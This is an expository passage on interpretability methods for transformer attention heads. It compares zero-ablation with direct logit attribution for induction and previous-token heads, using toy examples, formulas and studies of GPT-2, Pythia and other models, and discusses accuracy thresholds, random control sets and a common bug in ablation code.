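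Penzai also estimates the effect of each head from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change. Slightly weakening any of the ten heads in the intact model has little effect. When all ten are disabled, restoring a small fraction ε of head 21.2 raises the average log probability of the correct digit by about 1.75ε. Head 21.2 therefore looks unimportant or very important depending on which other heads are active. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* raises a related objection, that gradient-based importance scores are local and can misrepresent a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model.

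The teaching model has 276 pairs of heads and about 16.8 million possible subsets of heads. Testing them all would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually use another measurement to choose which sets to test. For example, they might test the heads with the highest induction scores.

The removed sets can also consist of features instead of heads. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports that the largest drop in token-copying accuracy from removing a single head was about 6.6 percentage points. It also reports results for features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler components. Removing the five features most associated with induction lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one. Small drops from removing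 individual parts are therefore compatible with a larger effect spread over many parts.

In the procedure above, every later component recomputes its output, so the score measures the head's total effect. In a model with LayerNorm, the normalisation scale is recomputed too, so even a last-layer head's logit drop will usually differ from its direct attribution. Other versions hold some later components, most often the attention patterns, at their values from the clean run.

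A drop in the score supports the claim that, in this model and on these inputs, setting this output to zero changes this metric by this much. The claim is also specific to the positions and heads ablated and to how later components were treated. If removing head 0.7 from the teaching model lowered second-copy accuracy by 60 points, that would be good evidence that the trained model relies on 0.7's output for this task. It wouldn't establish that 0.7 raises the correct token's logit, or that a model trained without 0.7 couldn't learn the task.

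### Zeroing the output or blocking the attention

A researcher can also disable a head by changing where it attends. Several methods do this, and they don't all remove the same thing.

Setting all of a head's attention weights to zero after the softmax is equivalent to zeroing its output, because the output is a sum weighted by those values. If a researcher instead blocks one position before the softmax by setting its attention score to minus infinity, the softmax gives that position no weight and spreads the freed weight over the remaining positions, so the head still produces an output.

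Head X in the toy model puts 0.9 of its attention on the first B and 0.1 on the start token, and its output adds 6.0 to the logit of B. Zeroing that output removes all 6.0. Blocking only X's attention to the first B moves all of its attention to the start token. X then adds only 0.6, so the logit of B falls by 5.4. The two drops are close because nearly all of X's contribution to the logit came from the first B.

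This makes blocking a more specific test of the induction account. If cutting only the link to the position N − 1 places back reduces performance as much as removing the whole head, then the head's contribution to the task probably comes through that link. If the reduction is much smaller, the head may already have been getting useful information from elsewhere, or it may have switched to another source once the researcher blocked its usual one. Zeroing the output can't separate these cases, because it removes everything the head writes.

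The Penzai tutorial disables a head by forcing it to put all its attention on the start token, because zeroing the attention might push the model's activations outside their normal range. Induction heads already tend to attend to the start token when they have nothing to copy, so this is a natural default for them. It would be less natural for a previous-token head, which has a previous token to attend to at nearly every position. A redirected head still writes the output that its output-value circuit computes from the start token, so its score may differ from a zero-ablation score.

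### The first large set of head ablations

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations in their study of 34 models, but that figure counts the same heads many times. Their small models have one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, so a series of six models has 252 heads. Removing each head at all 200 saved points in training gives 50,400 ablations. Repeating the ablations let them see when during training each head began to matter.

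"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction heads account for in-context learning, which it defines as a model's improvement at predicting text as it sees more of it. Its in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. A more negative score means the extra context reduces the loss more. In models with at least two layers, induction heads form during a short period early in training, and over the same period this reduction in loss grows from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4.

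Removing induction heads from the small attention-only models greatly reduced this gain. Olsson and colleagues conclude that almost all of these models' in-context learning seems to come from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Their two-layer model has 24 heads and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the same as the teaching model, so the result is a reasonable guide to what the teaching model's induction heads do. But the study measured the effect of ablation on ordinary text and used random repeated tokens only to identify the induction heads, so its ablations don't show how much accuracy drops on the repeated-sequence task.

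For a second measure, the researchers recorded the loss on 10,000 separate tokens before and after the transition during training, then checked whether removing a head shifted those losses back towards their earlier values. Removing induction heads did. Olsson and colleagues list one unexplained exception on each measure. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head also appeared to reverse the transition. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads moved the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

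These main results come from runs that keep every attention pattern as it was in the clean run. Removing a previous-token head therefore doesn't change where later heads attend, even when that attention originally depended on the removed head's output. This makes the scores weak evidence of how much a model depends on its previous-token heads.

The study also found that removing most of the *other* heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this comes from how they defined the score. A model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from earlier text in the passage. If removing a head damages the general knowledge, the earlier text accounts for more of the successful predictions. For example, if a removal raises the loss on the 50th token by 0.3 and on the 500th by 0.1, the model has become worse at both, but the gap between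 them has grown by 0.2, which counts as more in-context learning. The same could happen on the repeated-sequence task if a researcher used the difference in loss between the two copies as the metric. Before describing a head as harmful, the researcher should check that removing it also lowers the loss on the second copy.

### Why the evidence was causal only for small models

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their six full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest has 1,600 heads, and each ablation needs a separate run, which takes far more compute than in a small model. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. In the large models, they showed that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training, but some other change might have produced both. They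 therefore call the large-model evidence correlational, and use "causal" only for the small models, where they removed heads and measured the result.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" distinguishes between small models with and without MLPs. In an attention-only model, all in-context learning must come from the heads, since nothing else carries information from earlier in the passage. With the attention patterns fixed, the heads' contributions also add up almost linearly, apart from the final rescaling, so removing heads one at a time is a principled way to measure how much each contributes. The paper rates as strong the evidence that induction heads provide *most* of the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

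For small models with MLPs, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong, but the evidence that they contribute the majority of it as only medium. The effect of removing a head can misrepresent its role because the MLPs react to the removal. Removing a head might shift the typical input to an MLP layer and disrupt its neurons, even if the head carried nothing useful for the task. Or an MLP might normally use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing just one would have little effect. This distinction seems right to me, and it applies equally to accuracy drops on repeated tokens.

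### Using ablation to check an attention score

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) use zero-ablation for a narrower purpose. They trace the formation of induction heads to particular training examples in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimate how much each example affected a chosen head, and test the estimates by retraining with the most influential examples removed or duplicated. They rank the examples using a form of direct logit attribution, which measures the head's direct contribution to the correct token on repeated random sequences. They use the head's induction score to follow it through training.

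The induction score measures only attention, so Chen and colleagues needed to check that the attention led to correct predictions. They built sequences containing a random pattern A B C, then a gap, then A B again, for which the correct next token is C. The head's score is the drop in the logit of C when they zero its output:

$$\Delta_h=\ell_{\text{clean}}(C\mid x)-\ell_{\text{ablated}}(C\mid x,\,h\leftarrow 0)$$

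They applied this to head 3.3 of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads. This matches the teaching model's total of 24 heads, but Pythia also has MLPs. The head's induction score rises from a noise level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, mostly between training steps 1,200 and 2,000. For the retraining tests, they selected the 100,000 most influential of 1,024,000 examples. Duplicating these examples made the head form sooner, and removing them delayed it.

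The logit drop rose over the same period of training as the induction score, and the retrained models ranked in the same order on both measures. The paper plots the drop but does not tabulate its size. This is better evidence than a single ablation of the finished model would be, because the attention pattern and the effect of removing the head changed together under several training conditions. The two would be unlikely to agree in this way if the attention pattern had no influence on the output.

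Chen and colleagues describe the identified heads as the causal drivers of the correct logits, which is a broad conclusion from a check on one head in a very small model. The check also uses the raw logit of C instead of its margin over A or B. The margin would have ruled out the problem seen in the toy model, where removing head Y caused a large drop in the correct logit but barely affected the prediction. In the larger models, the test may also need to include more than one head. In Pythia-160M, the same kind of change to the training data weakened some induction heads, one by 0.26 on the induction score, and strengthened others.

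## When is a drop in accuracy good evidence?

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top guess is right. Removing a head can weaken many predictions without changing any top guess, or it can flip a few predictions that were barely right. Interpreting an accuracy drop therefore requires knowing how confident the model was before the ablation, whether the code removed the intended head, and how much removing other heads lowers accuracy.

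### Accuracy as a threshold on the margin

The top guess is correct when the correct token's margin over its strongest rival is positive:

$$m_i=z_i(t_{i+1})-\max_{v\neq t_{i+1}}z_i(v)>0$$

An ablation therefore changes accuracy only where it pushes a margin across zero. With one rival token, a prediction stays right if its margin falls from 9 to 4 but becomes wrong if its margin falls from 1 to −1, even though the first drop is 2.5 times as large.

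The invented example below uses a test with four positions, and each head affects only one of them. When the correct token has a single rival, its log probability is $-\ln(1+e^{-m})$, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities.

| Head removed | Margin before | Margin after | Margin lost | Nats lost | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.02 | right |
| Q | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.55 | right |
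| R | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.00 | wrong |
| S | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | wrong |

The ranking is P, Q, R, S by margin lost and R, Q, S, P by log probability. Accuracy drops by 25 points for both R and S, even though S barely changed anything, and does not drop for P or Q.

If ablating a head lowered every margin by the same amount d, accuracy would fall by the share of positions with margins between 0 and d. If a tenth of a model's margins were between 0 and 2 and the rest were above 5, accuracy would fall by ten percentage points whether ablation lowered every margin by 2 or by 5. Accuracy drops are therefore hard to compare between models, or between block lengths in the same model.

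Log probability is graded, but it is less sensitive to a change in the correct token's logit when that token is already likely. If the correct token has probability p and its logit falls slightly while the others stay the same, the log probability falls by 1 − p times as much. Near certainty that factor is close to zero, which is why ablating head P lowered the log probability by only 0.02 nats. The margin has the same scale at every level of confidence, but it also includes damage that is far too small to change a prediction.

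Accuracy scores each position as right or wrong, so a few extreme values can't dominate the average as they can with a graded measure. A mean drop of 0.4 nats could come from a small drop at every position or from a 20-nat drop at one position in 50, and the change in accuracy helps distinguish these cases. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy alongside a graded measure.

### Floors and ceilings

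Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task and, for comparison, an addition task. Each copying prompt lists four common English words, each a single token, then a full stop, then the first three words again. The correct next token is the fourth word. Each addition prompt asks for the sum of two numbers from 1 to 20. The model got 199 of 200 copying prompts right (99.5%) and none of the 200 sums.

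No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%, so accuracy can't show whether a head contributes anything to the sums. When accuracy is near 100%, it has plenty of room to fall, but it won't change if the damage leaves the top guess in place.

The average log probability was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, and it could rise or fall on both. A value of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 44%. The model's top guess on copying was still almost always right, because the remaining 56% was spread over other tokens. An ablation could cut the typical probability to 29% and perhaps leave every top guess unchanged. Huang therefore used log probability to choose and test heads.

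A different problem arises when accuracy starts just above the floor, because ablation can then lower it only slightly. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for small groups of induction heads in several larger models. In the test, a sequence of 256 tokens contains one pair of random tokens, A B, and ends with A, and the model must predict B. Before any ablation, OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, gets 1.0% right, and the two other models of that class get 4.1% and 4.8%.

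An accuracy of 1.0% on 2,000 sequences is 20 correct answers. A fall from 20 to nearly zero is too large to be chance, so the heads probably matter. Finer comparisons are much weaker evidence. Xu reports that heads above a standard attention threshold account for 95% of the full ablation effect in OLMo 1B, but with a baseline of 20 correct answers, one sequence accounts for 5% of that effect.

Xu also reports a case where a drop in accuracy is good evidence. A model with 51 million parameters learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in its input with about 96% accuracy. Zeroing four first-layer heads lowered accuracy to about 20%, a drop too large to come from a few borderline predictions. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer left accuracy unchanged.

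### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang's study began with a bug. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers per position, and the attention code joins the results of all 12 heads in a layer into a list of 768. It then multiplies the list by an output matrix and returns the product:

$$\text{attention output}=W_O\,[u^{(1)};\dots;u^{(12)}]+b=\sum_{k}W_O^{(k)}u^{(k)}+b$$

Here $u^{(k)}$ is head $k$'s 64 numbers and $W_O^{(k)}$ is the slice of $W_O$ that acts on them, so $W_O^{(k)}u^{(k)}$ is the head's output. Setting $u^{(k)}$ to zero removes exactly this term.

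The returned vector also has 768 entries, but each is a sum over all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Suppose a layer has two heads and two channels, and the heads write (2, 1) and (1, −3), which add up to (3, −2). Removing the first head should leave (1, −3). Zeroing the first channel leaves (0, −2), because it removes what both heads wrote to that channel and keeps what both wrote to the second.

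Huang found this mistake in an existing piece of ablation code and compared the code's scores with correct ones for all 144 heads. The correlation was 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On average, the two scores for a head differed by 0.067 nats. This is more than twice the effect of a typical head, so for most heads the error is larger than the effect being measured. Huang calls the error comparable to the effect of the most important heads, but their average effect is much larger, at 0.412 nats.

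The faulty code runs without errors, changes the logits, and ranks some heads well above the others. It might even produce a pattern that looks meaningful. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists channels 138 and 447 as the two with the largest activations in GPT-2's residual stream. Because the faulty code divides the channels into slices of 64, it would assign channel 138 to head 2 and channel 447 to head 6 in every layer. If the same head number stands out in layer after layer, the code is worth rechecking.

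The fix is to edit a head's values before multiplying them by the output matrix. TransformerLens names these values for each head, so a researcher can edit them directly. In a standard PyTorch model, Huang and Xu both attach a function that edits the output matrix's input just before the multiplication.

### Five heads that pass some of the tests

With the corrected code, Huang split the 200 copying examples in half before measuring any head, then used the discovery half only to choose heads and the held-out half only to evaluate them. This matters because the top five of 144 noisy scores will tend to include heads that scored high by chance on that sample.

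The five heads whose removal lowered log probability the most on the discovery half were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out half, removing one of them lowered log probability by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474. This figure averages five separate ablations, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together.

Huang compared this with two kinds of control. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average damage was 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% of sets ranged from −0.033 to 0.113. Another 1,000 sets matched the layers of the chosen heads, each with three other heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. These averaged 0.051, with a range of 0.001 to 0.098. The matched sets matter because removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing heads from others, whatever the heads' function.

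To turn such a comparison into a p-value, Huang counts the number k of B control sets that do at least as much damage as the chosen heads:

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Both comparisons gave p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. But Huang chose the five heads because removing them did the most damage, then tested whether removing them did more damage than removing others. The rank correlation between head scores on the two halves was 0.974, and with a ranking that stable, the top five will almost always outscore a random set. The result shows that the ranking is reproducible, but not that the five heads have anything to do with copying in particular.

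To test that, Huang subtracted the damage on arithmetic from the damage on copying. The difference for the five heads was 0.139 nats. Removing one of these heads therefore did about 0.27 nats of damage on arithmetic, two thirds of the damage on copying. For random sets, the difference averaged 0.011 nats, and the middle 90% ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, which includes the chosen heads' value (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the outcome. Removing the chosen heads again did more damage than removing either set of controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

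The subtraction may be somewhat biased against the copying task. At that task's typical probability of 44%, a small drop in the correct token's logit lowers its log probability by only 0.56 times as much. On the sums, where the typical probability is below 0.1%, it lowers the log probability by almost the full amount. The same drop in the logit would therefore count for nearly twice as much on arithmetic. Comparing margins would remove this bias, and a control task that the model can do would be better still. Even so, the data give no good reason to call these heads copying heads.

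The specificity result was different in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with six layers of 12 heads. The faulty and correct scores were again unrelated (a correlation of 0.001 and no shared heads in the top five), and arithmetic accuracy was again 0%. Copying accuracy was 90.0%, further from the ceiling than in GPT-2 small. The top five heads were 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2 and 5.0. Removing one raised the loss on held-out examples by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random sets and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. The loss rose by 0.492 nats more on copying than on arithmetic (p = 0.001), so most of the damage was specific to copying. The method therefore doesn't always fail as it did on GPT-2 small.

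### Heads with high induction scores are missing from the list

None of Huang's five heads is among the induction heads that other researchers have identified in GPT-2 small. Wang ranked heads by induction score on blocks of 128 random tokens repeated once, and the top five were 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks between two names, also puts 5.5 and 6.9 in the top five, using repeated blocks of 100 random tokens. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) found that 5.1 had the highest score.

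Wang also removed the five high-scoring heads, with a different procedure from Huang's:

| | Huang's five heads | Wang's five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
| Chosen by | damage when removed | induction score |
| Copying input | list of four words | 128 random tokens, repeated |
| Ablation | one at a time, set to zero | all together, set to their average |
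| Extra loss on copying | 0.41 nats per head | 7.4 nats for all five |
| Extra loss elsewhere | 0.27 nats per head, on arithmetic | 0.09 nats for all five, on ordinary text |

The tasks and ablations differ, so the contrast within each column is more informative than the sizes of the losses, which aren't comparable across columns. Ablating Wang's heads affected copying about 80 times as much as ordinary text, while ablating Huang's affected copying only about 1.5 times as much as arithmetic. Wang's ablation removed 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition, measured as the difference in loss between the two copies.

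The high-scoring heads were probably active on Huang's prompts. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), head 5.5 has an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one preceding token matches, and head 5.1's score rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two or more tokens match. In Huang's prompts three words match, so both heads probably attended to the right token. They may still have missed the top five because Huang removed heads one at a time, and another head doing the same job can compensate for the missing one.

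Three of Huang's heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads in the two-step sense, but they could help in another way. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes 0.10 as a fuzzy duplicate-token head, which attends rather diffusely to earlier copies of the current token. Ji-An and colleagues describe a mechanism in which such a head passes on the position of the earlier copy, and a later head uses that position to attend to the token after the copy. But *Interpretability in the Wild* found no earlier heads that significantly influence the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads in the naming task.

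I think general damage is the more likely explanation for the first-layer heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP destroys performance on almost any task. One guess, from TransformerLens, is that later layers read the input tokens mostly from this MLP's output, which makes it a kind of extended embedding. The first MLP reads what the first-layer heads write, so zeroing one of those heads could make it harder for later layers to tell tokens apart. That would hurt both copying and arithmetic, which is what Huang observed.

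Head 11.0 needs a different explanation because it's in the last layer, so no later head can use its output. Its effect must pass through the final MLP and normalisation or go straight to the logits. Direct logit attribution would show how much goes straight to the logits.

A head may rank high in an ablation because it supplies something every task needs, and a head that does the copying may rank low because other heads do it too. Huang classifies the results for the five heads as an intervention effect that replicates, which is in the middle of the paper's scale of causal claims, from correlation to a mechanistic role. Huang does not claim that they perform induction.

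### Checks for the repeated-sequence task

The teaching model allows an exact test of the ablation code. Zeroing one of its second-layer heads must lower the correct token's logit by exactly that head's direct logit attribution, so any difference beyond rounding error indicates a bug. In a larger model, the researcher can subtract the layer's ablated attention output from the clean one and check that the difference equals the head's output. Huang's code also tests that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. This catches the easy mistake of leaving one head's ablation in place when a sweep moves to the next head.

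Random tokens are easy to generate, so there is no reason to score heads on the same blocks used to choose them. In Huang's task, the answer is always four positions back, always comes just before the full stop, and is the only listed word that hasn't yet appeared twice. A model could use any of these clues without matching the sequence. Scoring every predictable position in a random block removes the last two clues, but with a fixed block length N the answer is still always N − 1 positions back, so it is also worth varying the length.

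Comparing the chosen heads with random ones is a more demanding test when the heads were chosen without using ablation results. Wang chose heads by induction score, so removing them was not guaranteed to hurt performance. Removing the five induction heads eliminated 60.8% of the gain from repetition, while removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer eliminated a median of 0.5% and at most 1.4%.

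About one in six of Huang's random sets should contain at least one of the five chosen heads, which makes the comparison slightly stricter. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) draws random heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score. This keeps other induction heads out of the comparison, but the controls may then come from quite different layers. A sensible compromise is to exclude the tested heads, draw controls from the same layers, and report the controls' induction scores.

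Sometimes the controls show that an experiment can't support a claim. Wang also grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect, and removed the whole group that contained most or all of the induction heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, removing the group destroyed all of the gain. But removing random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of it, and removing random sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed 63.5%. Wang therefore doesn't count this model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group held 443 of 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in many layers, so every layer-matched control had to include some of the group's members. Removing those controls destroyed 90.5% of the gain, while removing controls from outside the group, without layer matching, destroyed 2.9%.

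One random control set is not enough. For a set of 24 heads in GPT-2 small, Wang measured a loss of 13.5% of the gain. The median loss for five matched random sets was 5.6%, but the loss for one of them was 36.1%. A researcher who drew only that set would have concluded that the 24 heads mattered less than random ones. With five random sets, Huang's formula can't give a p-value below 1/6. This limit hardly matters when the gap is 60.8% against 1.4%, but it does for smaller effects.

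The unrelated task should be one where the model has room to get worse. Ordinary text is a good choice, and so is the first copy of the block, which every run already includes. When Wang removed the five induction heads, the loss on the second copy rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, while the loss on the first copy fell from 12.61 to 12.51. If removing a head damaged the model generally, ordinary text would probably become much harder to predict as well.

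Finally, an accuracy drop needs a confidence interval that reflects how the data were drawn. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the drop each time. For this task it should resample whole blocks, because a chance duplicate or an odd token can affect several predictions in the same block. A batch of 20 blocks of 50 tokens contains 980 predictable tokens but only 20 independent blocks, so resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow.

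## Why do the two methods sometimes disagree?

Direct logit attribution measures only what a head's output adds to a logit directly through the unembedding. Zero-ablation also includes the effects of any changes in later components when that output is removed. The two scores can therefore differ in size, and even in sign, when both are computed correctly.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Let $h$ be a head's output and $r(h)$ the sum of what all later components write when the head works normally. When its output is zero, they write $r(0)$ instead. If $z(h, r)$ is a logit or a margin, then

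$$\text{direct}=z(h,r(h))-z(0,r(h))$$

$$\text{indirect}=z(0,r(h))-z(0,r(0))$$

$$\text{total}=z(h,r(h))-z(0,r(0))$$

The direct effect is the drop in $z$ when we delete the head's output but keep later components' outputs fixed. The indirect effect is the further drop when we let those outputs change in response to the deletion. The two effects add up to the total effect because the $z(0,r(h))$ terms cancel.

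Without LayerNorm, the logit of token t is a plain sum, so the direct effect is $w_t\cdot h$, which is the head's attribution. The indirect effect is $w_t\cdot(r(h)-r(0))$, the change in the later components' own attributions. A researcher can therefore find out where an indirect effect comes from by scoring every component in both the ordinary run and the ablated run. In the invented four-head model, removing the previous-token head changes the margin of B over C like this:

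| Item in the sum | Ordinary run | Head removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Head X | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Head Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Head Z | −1.9 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Only 0.1 of the 3.7 drop is direct. The other 3.6 is indirect, combining a drop of 5.5 because X no longer finds B with an increase of 1.9 because Z no longer suppresses B.

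In one experiment, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each component's direct contribution to the logits and leaves the rest of the computation alone. In another, it multiplies the component's output by zero before that output enters the residual stream, which also removes the component's effect on every later layer. With a final LayerNorm, even the direct part of the effect of zeroing only approximately equals the attribution. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by attribution and adds up the scores of chosen sets, but does not treat these sums as a breakdown of an intervention's true effect, because normalisation and later interactions can be nonlinear.

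### When the scores have to agree

Suppose head k is in the last layer of a model with no MLPs and no LayerNorm, so that each logit is a sum of one term for the embedding and one for each head. Zeroing head k leaves the embedding unchanged. It leaves the earlier heads unchanged because they have already computed their outputs, and the other last-layer heads unchanged because they read the residual stream before head k writes to it. Every term in the sum is therefore the same as before, except that head k's term is now zero. Subtracting the two sums gives

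$$z_i(t)-z_i^{(k\leftarrow 0)}(t)=w_t\cdot h_i^{(k)}$$

The right-hand side is the head's attribution for t, and this holds for every token and every position.

In the two-layer teaching model, induction heads 1.4 and 1.10 meet these conditions. If a researcher finds that 1.4 has an attribution of 5 and that zeroing it lowers the correct logit by 5, the second result follows arithmetically from the first and does not independently confirm it. The accuracy drop is not independent confirmation either, because the researcher could have predicted it from the ordinary run by subtracting 1.4's contribution to each logit and counting how many top guesses change. Independent evidence about 1.4 has to come from something else, such as where it attends.

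A final LayerNorm loosens the match only slightly. Removing the head changes the scale from σ to σ′, so if $a(t)$ is the attribution and per-token biases are left out,

$$z^{(k\leftarrow 0)}(t)=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\bigl(z(t)-a(t)\bigr)$$

If a head contributes 3 to a margin of 4 and removing it lowers σ by 10%, the remaining margin is 1.11 instead of 1. The rescaling multiplies all the remaining logits by the same positive number, so it can't change which token ranks first.

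In the small attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues ablated, induction heads form in the last layer, so ablating one measures almost only its direct effect. That effect is causal, but measuring it doesn't provide evidence separate from attribution. The two methods overlap less in larger models. In their five- and six-layer models with MLPs, induction heads form more often in the second-to-last layer, and in their 24- and 40-layer models most form before the halfway point. Those heads can also act through many later components.

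### Four combinations of scores

| Attribution | Cost of removal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The only strong induction head in a two-layer model |
| Near zero | High | A previous-token head |
| High | Near zero | An early head whose output later heads erase |
| Near zero | Near zero | A head that attends to the start token and writes almost nothing |

In the toy model, head X scores high on both methods, while the previous-token head has a low attribution score even though removing it has a large effect. The first-layer heads on Huang's list may also affect the prediction indirectly.

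The two methods can disagree when later heads erase an early head's output. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the margin, and later heads respond to its output by subtracting 2.7. If the early head is removed, the later heads no longer subtract 2.7, so the margin falls by only 0.3. The early head's attribution is therefore ten times its total effect.

Two scores near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because two previous-token heads that write the same record could both score that way.

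### Tracing the previous-token head's effect

A previous-token head has near-zero attribution because its useful output is at a different position from the prediction. In the sequence A B C A B C, the model predicts B from position 4, so attribution measures the head's output there, which records that C came just before. The head records that A came before B at position 2, and that information can reach the logits at position 4 only through a later attention head. Choosing a different rival token or averaging over more sequences won't make attribution detect this indirect contribution.

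The induction head reads that record through its keys, so the record affects the prediction by changing where the induction head attends. To isolate this route, a researcher can compare a full ablation, in which everything after the ablated head is recomputed, with a "pattern-preserving ablation" (Olsson and colleagues' term). For the pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher runs the intact model and saves every attention pattern, then runs the model again with the ablated head's output set to zero and all heads forced to use their saved patterns. Later heads still compute new values from the changed residual stream, but they attend to the same places as before.

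Suppose X and Z in the toy model copy only B's embedding from position 2. With their attention held fixed, removing the previous-token head lowers the margin by 0.1. The full ablation lowers it by 3.7, so the other 3.6 comes from the change in where X and Z attend.

With the attention patterns fixed, ablating a head in an attention-only model subtracts its direct contribution to the logits and any contributions it makes through later heads that copy its output.

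*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also describes both versions and reports that they gave similar results. This suggests that the heads removed in that study did not work mainly by changing where later heads attend, but it is not evidence that the same is true of a previous-token head on repeated tokens.

A path-specific test can show which later head uses the record and how, which holding every pattern fixed does not. It removes one head's output from a single input of one later component. In the teaching model, a researcher could subtract 0.7's output from the residual stream that 1.4 uses to compute its keys, leaving the inputs to its queries and values, and to all other heads, unchanged. If the two-step account is right, 1.4 should lose its attention stripe and most of its contribution to the correct logit. Subtracting the same output from the input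 to 1.4's queries or values should have much less effect. The model's accuracy might barely drop in either case, because 1.10's keys would be unchanged.

The test can also separate the standard mechanism from the position-based one, which an induction score would not distinguish. Olsson and colleagues report evidence in GPT-2 of the position-based mechanism, in which the induction head uses the earlier copy's position in its query. Cutting the queries would disable this mechanism, and cutting the keys would disable the standard one.

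Another check uses the weights and needs no ablation. For each later head, Olsson and colleagues calculated how strongly its query-key weights match the current token with what previous-token heads write into the keys. In small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with how much the head attended to the right position on repeated random tokens.

### Indirect effects through MLPs

A head can also have an indirect effect that doesn't involve attention patterns. It might write a vector that raises no relevant logit until a later MLP transforms it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that no linear measure can detect such a contribution, including versions of attribution that learn a correction for each layer.

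Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a possible example in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They studied calculations in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. They replayed the model's own solution up to the wrong sign, zeroed one head's output at that position, and measured the change in the wrong sign's margin over the right one.

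Heads 60.4 and 60.5 had direct attributions of about zero, yet zeroing either one changed the wrong sign's margin on 73 integration errors that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. Zeroing 60.5 lowered the margin by 0.45 logits, and zeroing 60.4 raised it by 0.51, though neither changed the sign in any of the cases. When the researchers zeroed all the heads labelled as pushing for the wrong sign, the margin fell by 0.80 and the sign changed in five cases. Zeroing a set of control heads moved the margin by only 0.02, so the effect is unlikely to come from the general disturbance of removing heads.

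Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLPs. If the direct effect really is zero, the total effect must be indirect, but the figures alone don't show whether it passes through later MLPs or through heads in the one remaining layer. An attribution of zero for even the top-ranked head is unusual. Gemma 3 rescales each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so it would be worth checking that the attribution code includes this step.

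### Large scores that later components cancel

An output can receive a high attribution and then disappear, as happens in the four-layer model studied by Dao and colleagues. They measured how much of head 0.2's output remained in the residual stream at each later point, on 300 samples of text. The proportion was about 1 after each of the first two layers, then fell to about 0 after the attention heads in the third. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output and together removed about 90% of it.

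To check that the six heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted 0.2's output from only the values read by the third layer's heads, leaving the residual stream unchanged. Much of the erasure stopped, so the heads were responding to 0.2's output rather than simply writing a fixed vector that happened to point the opposite way.

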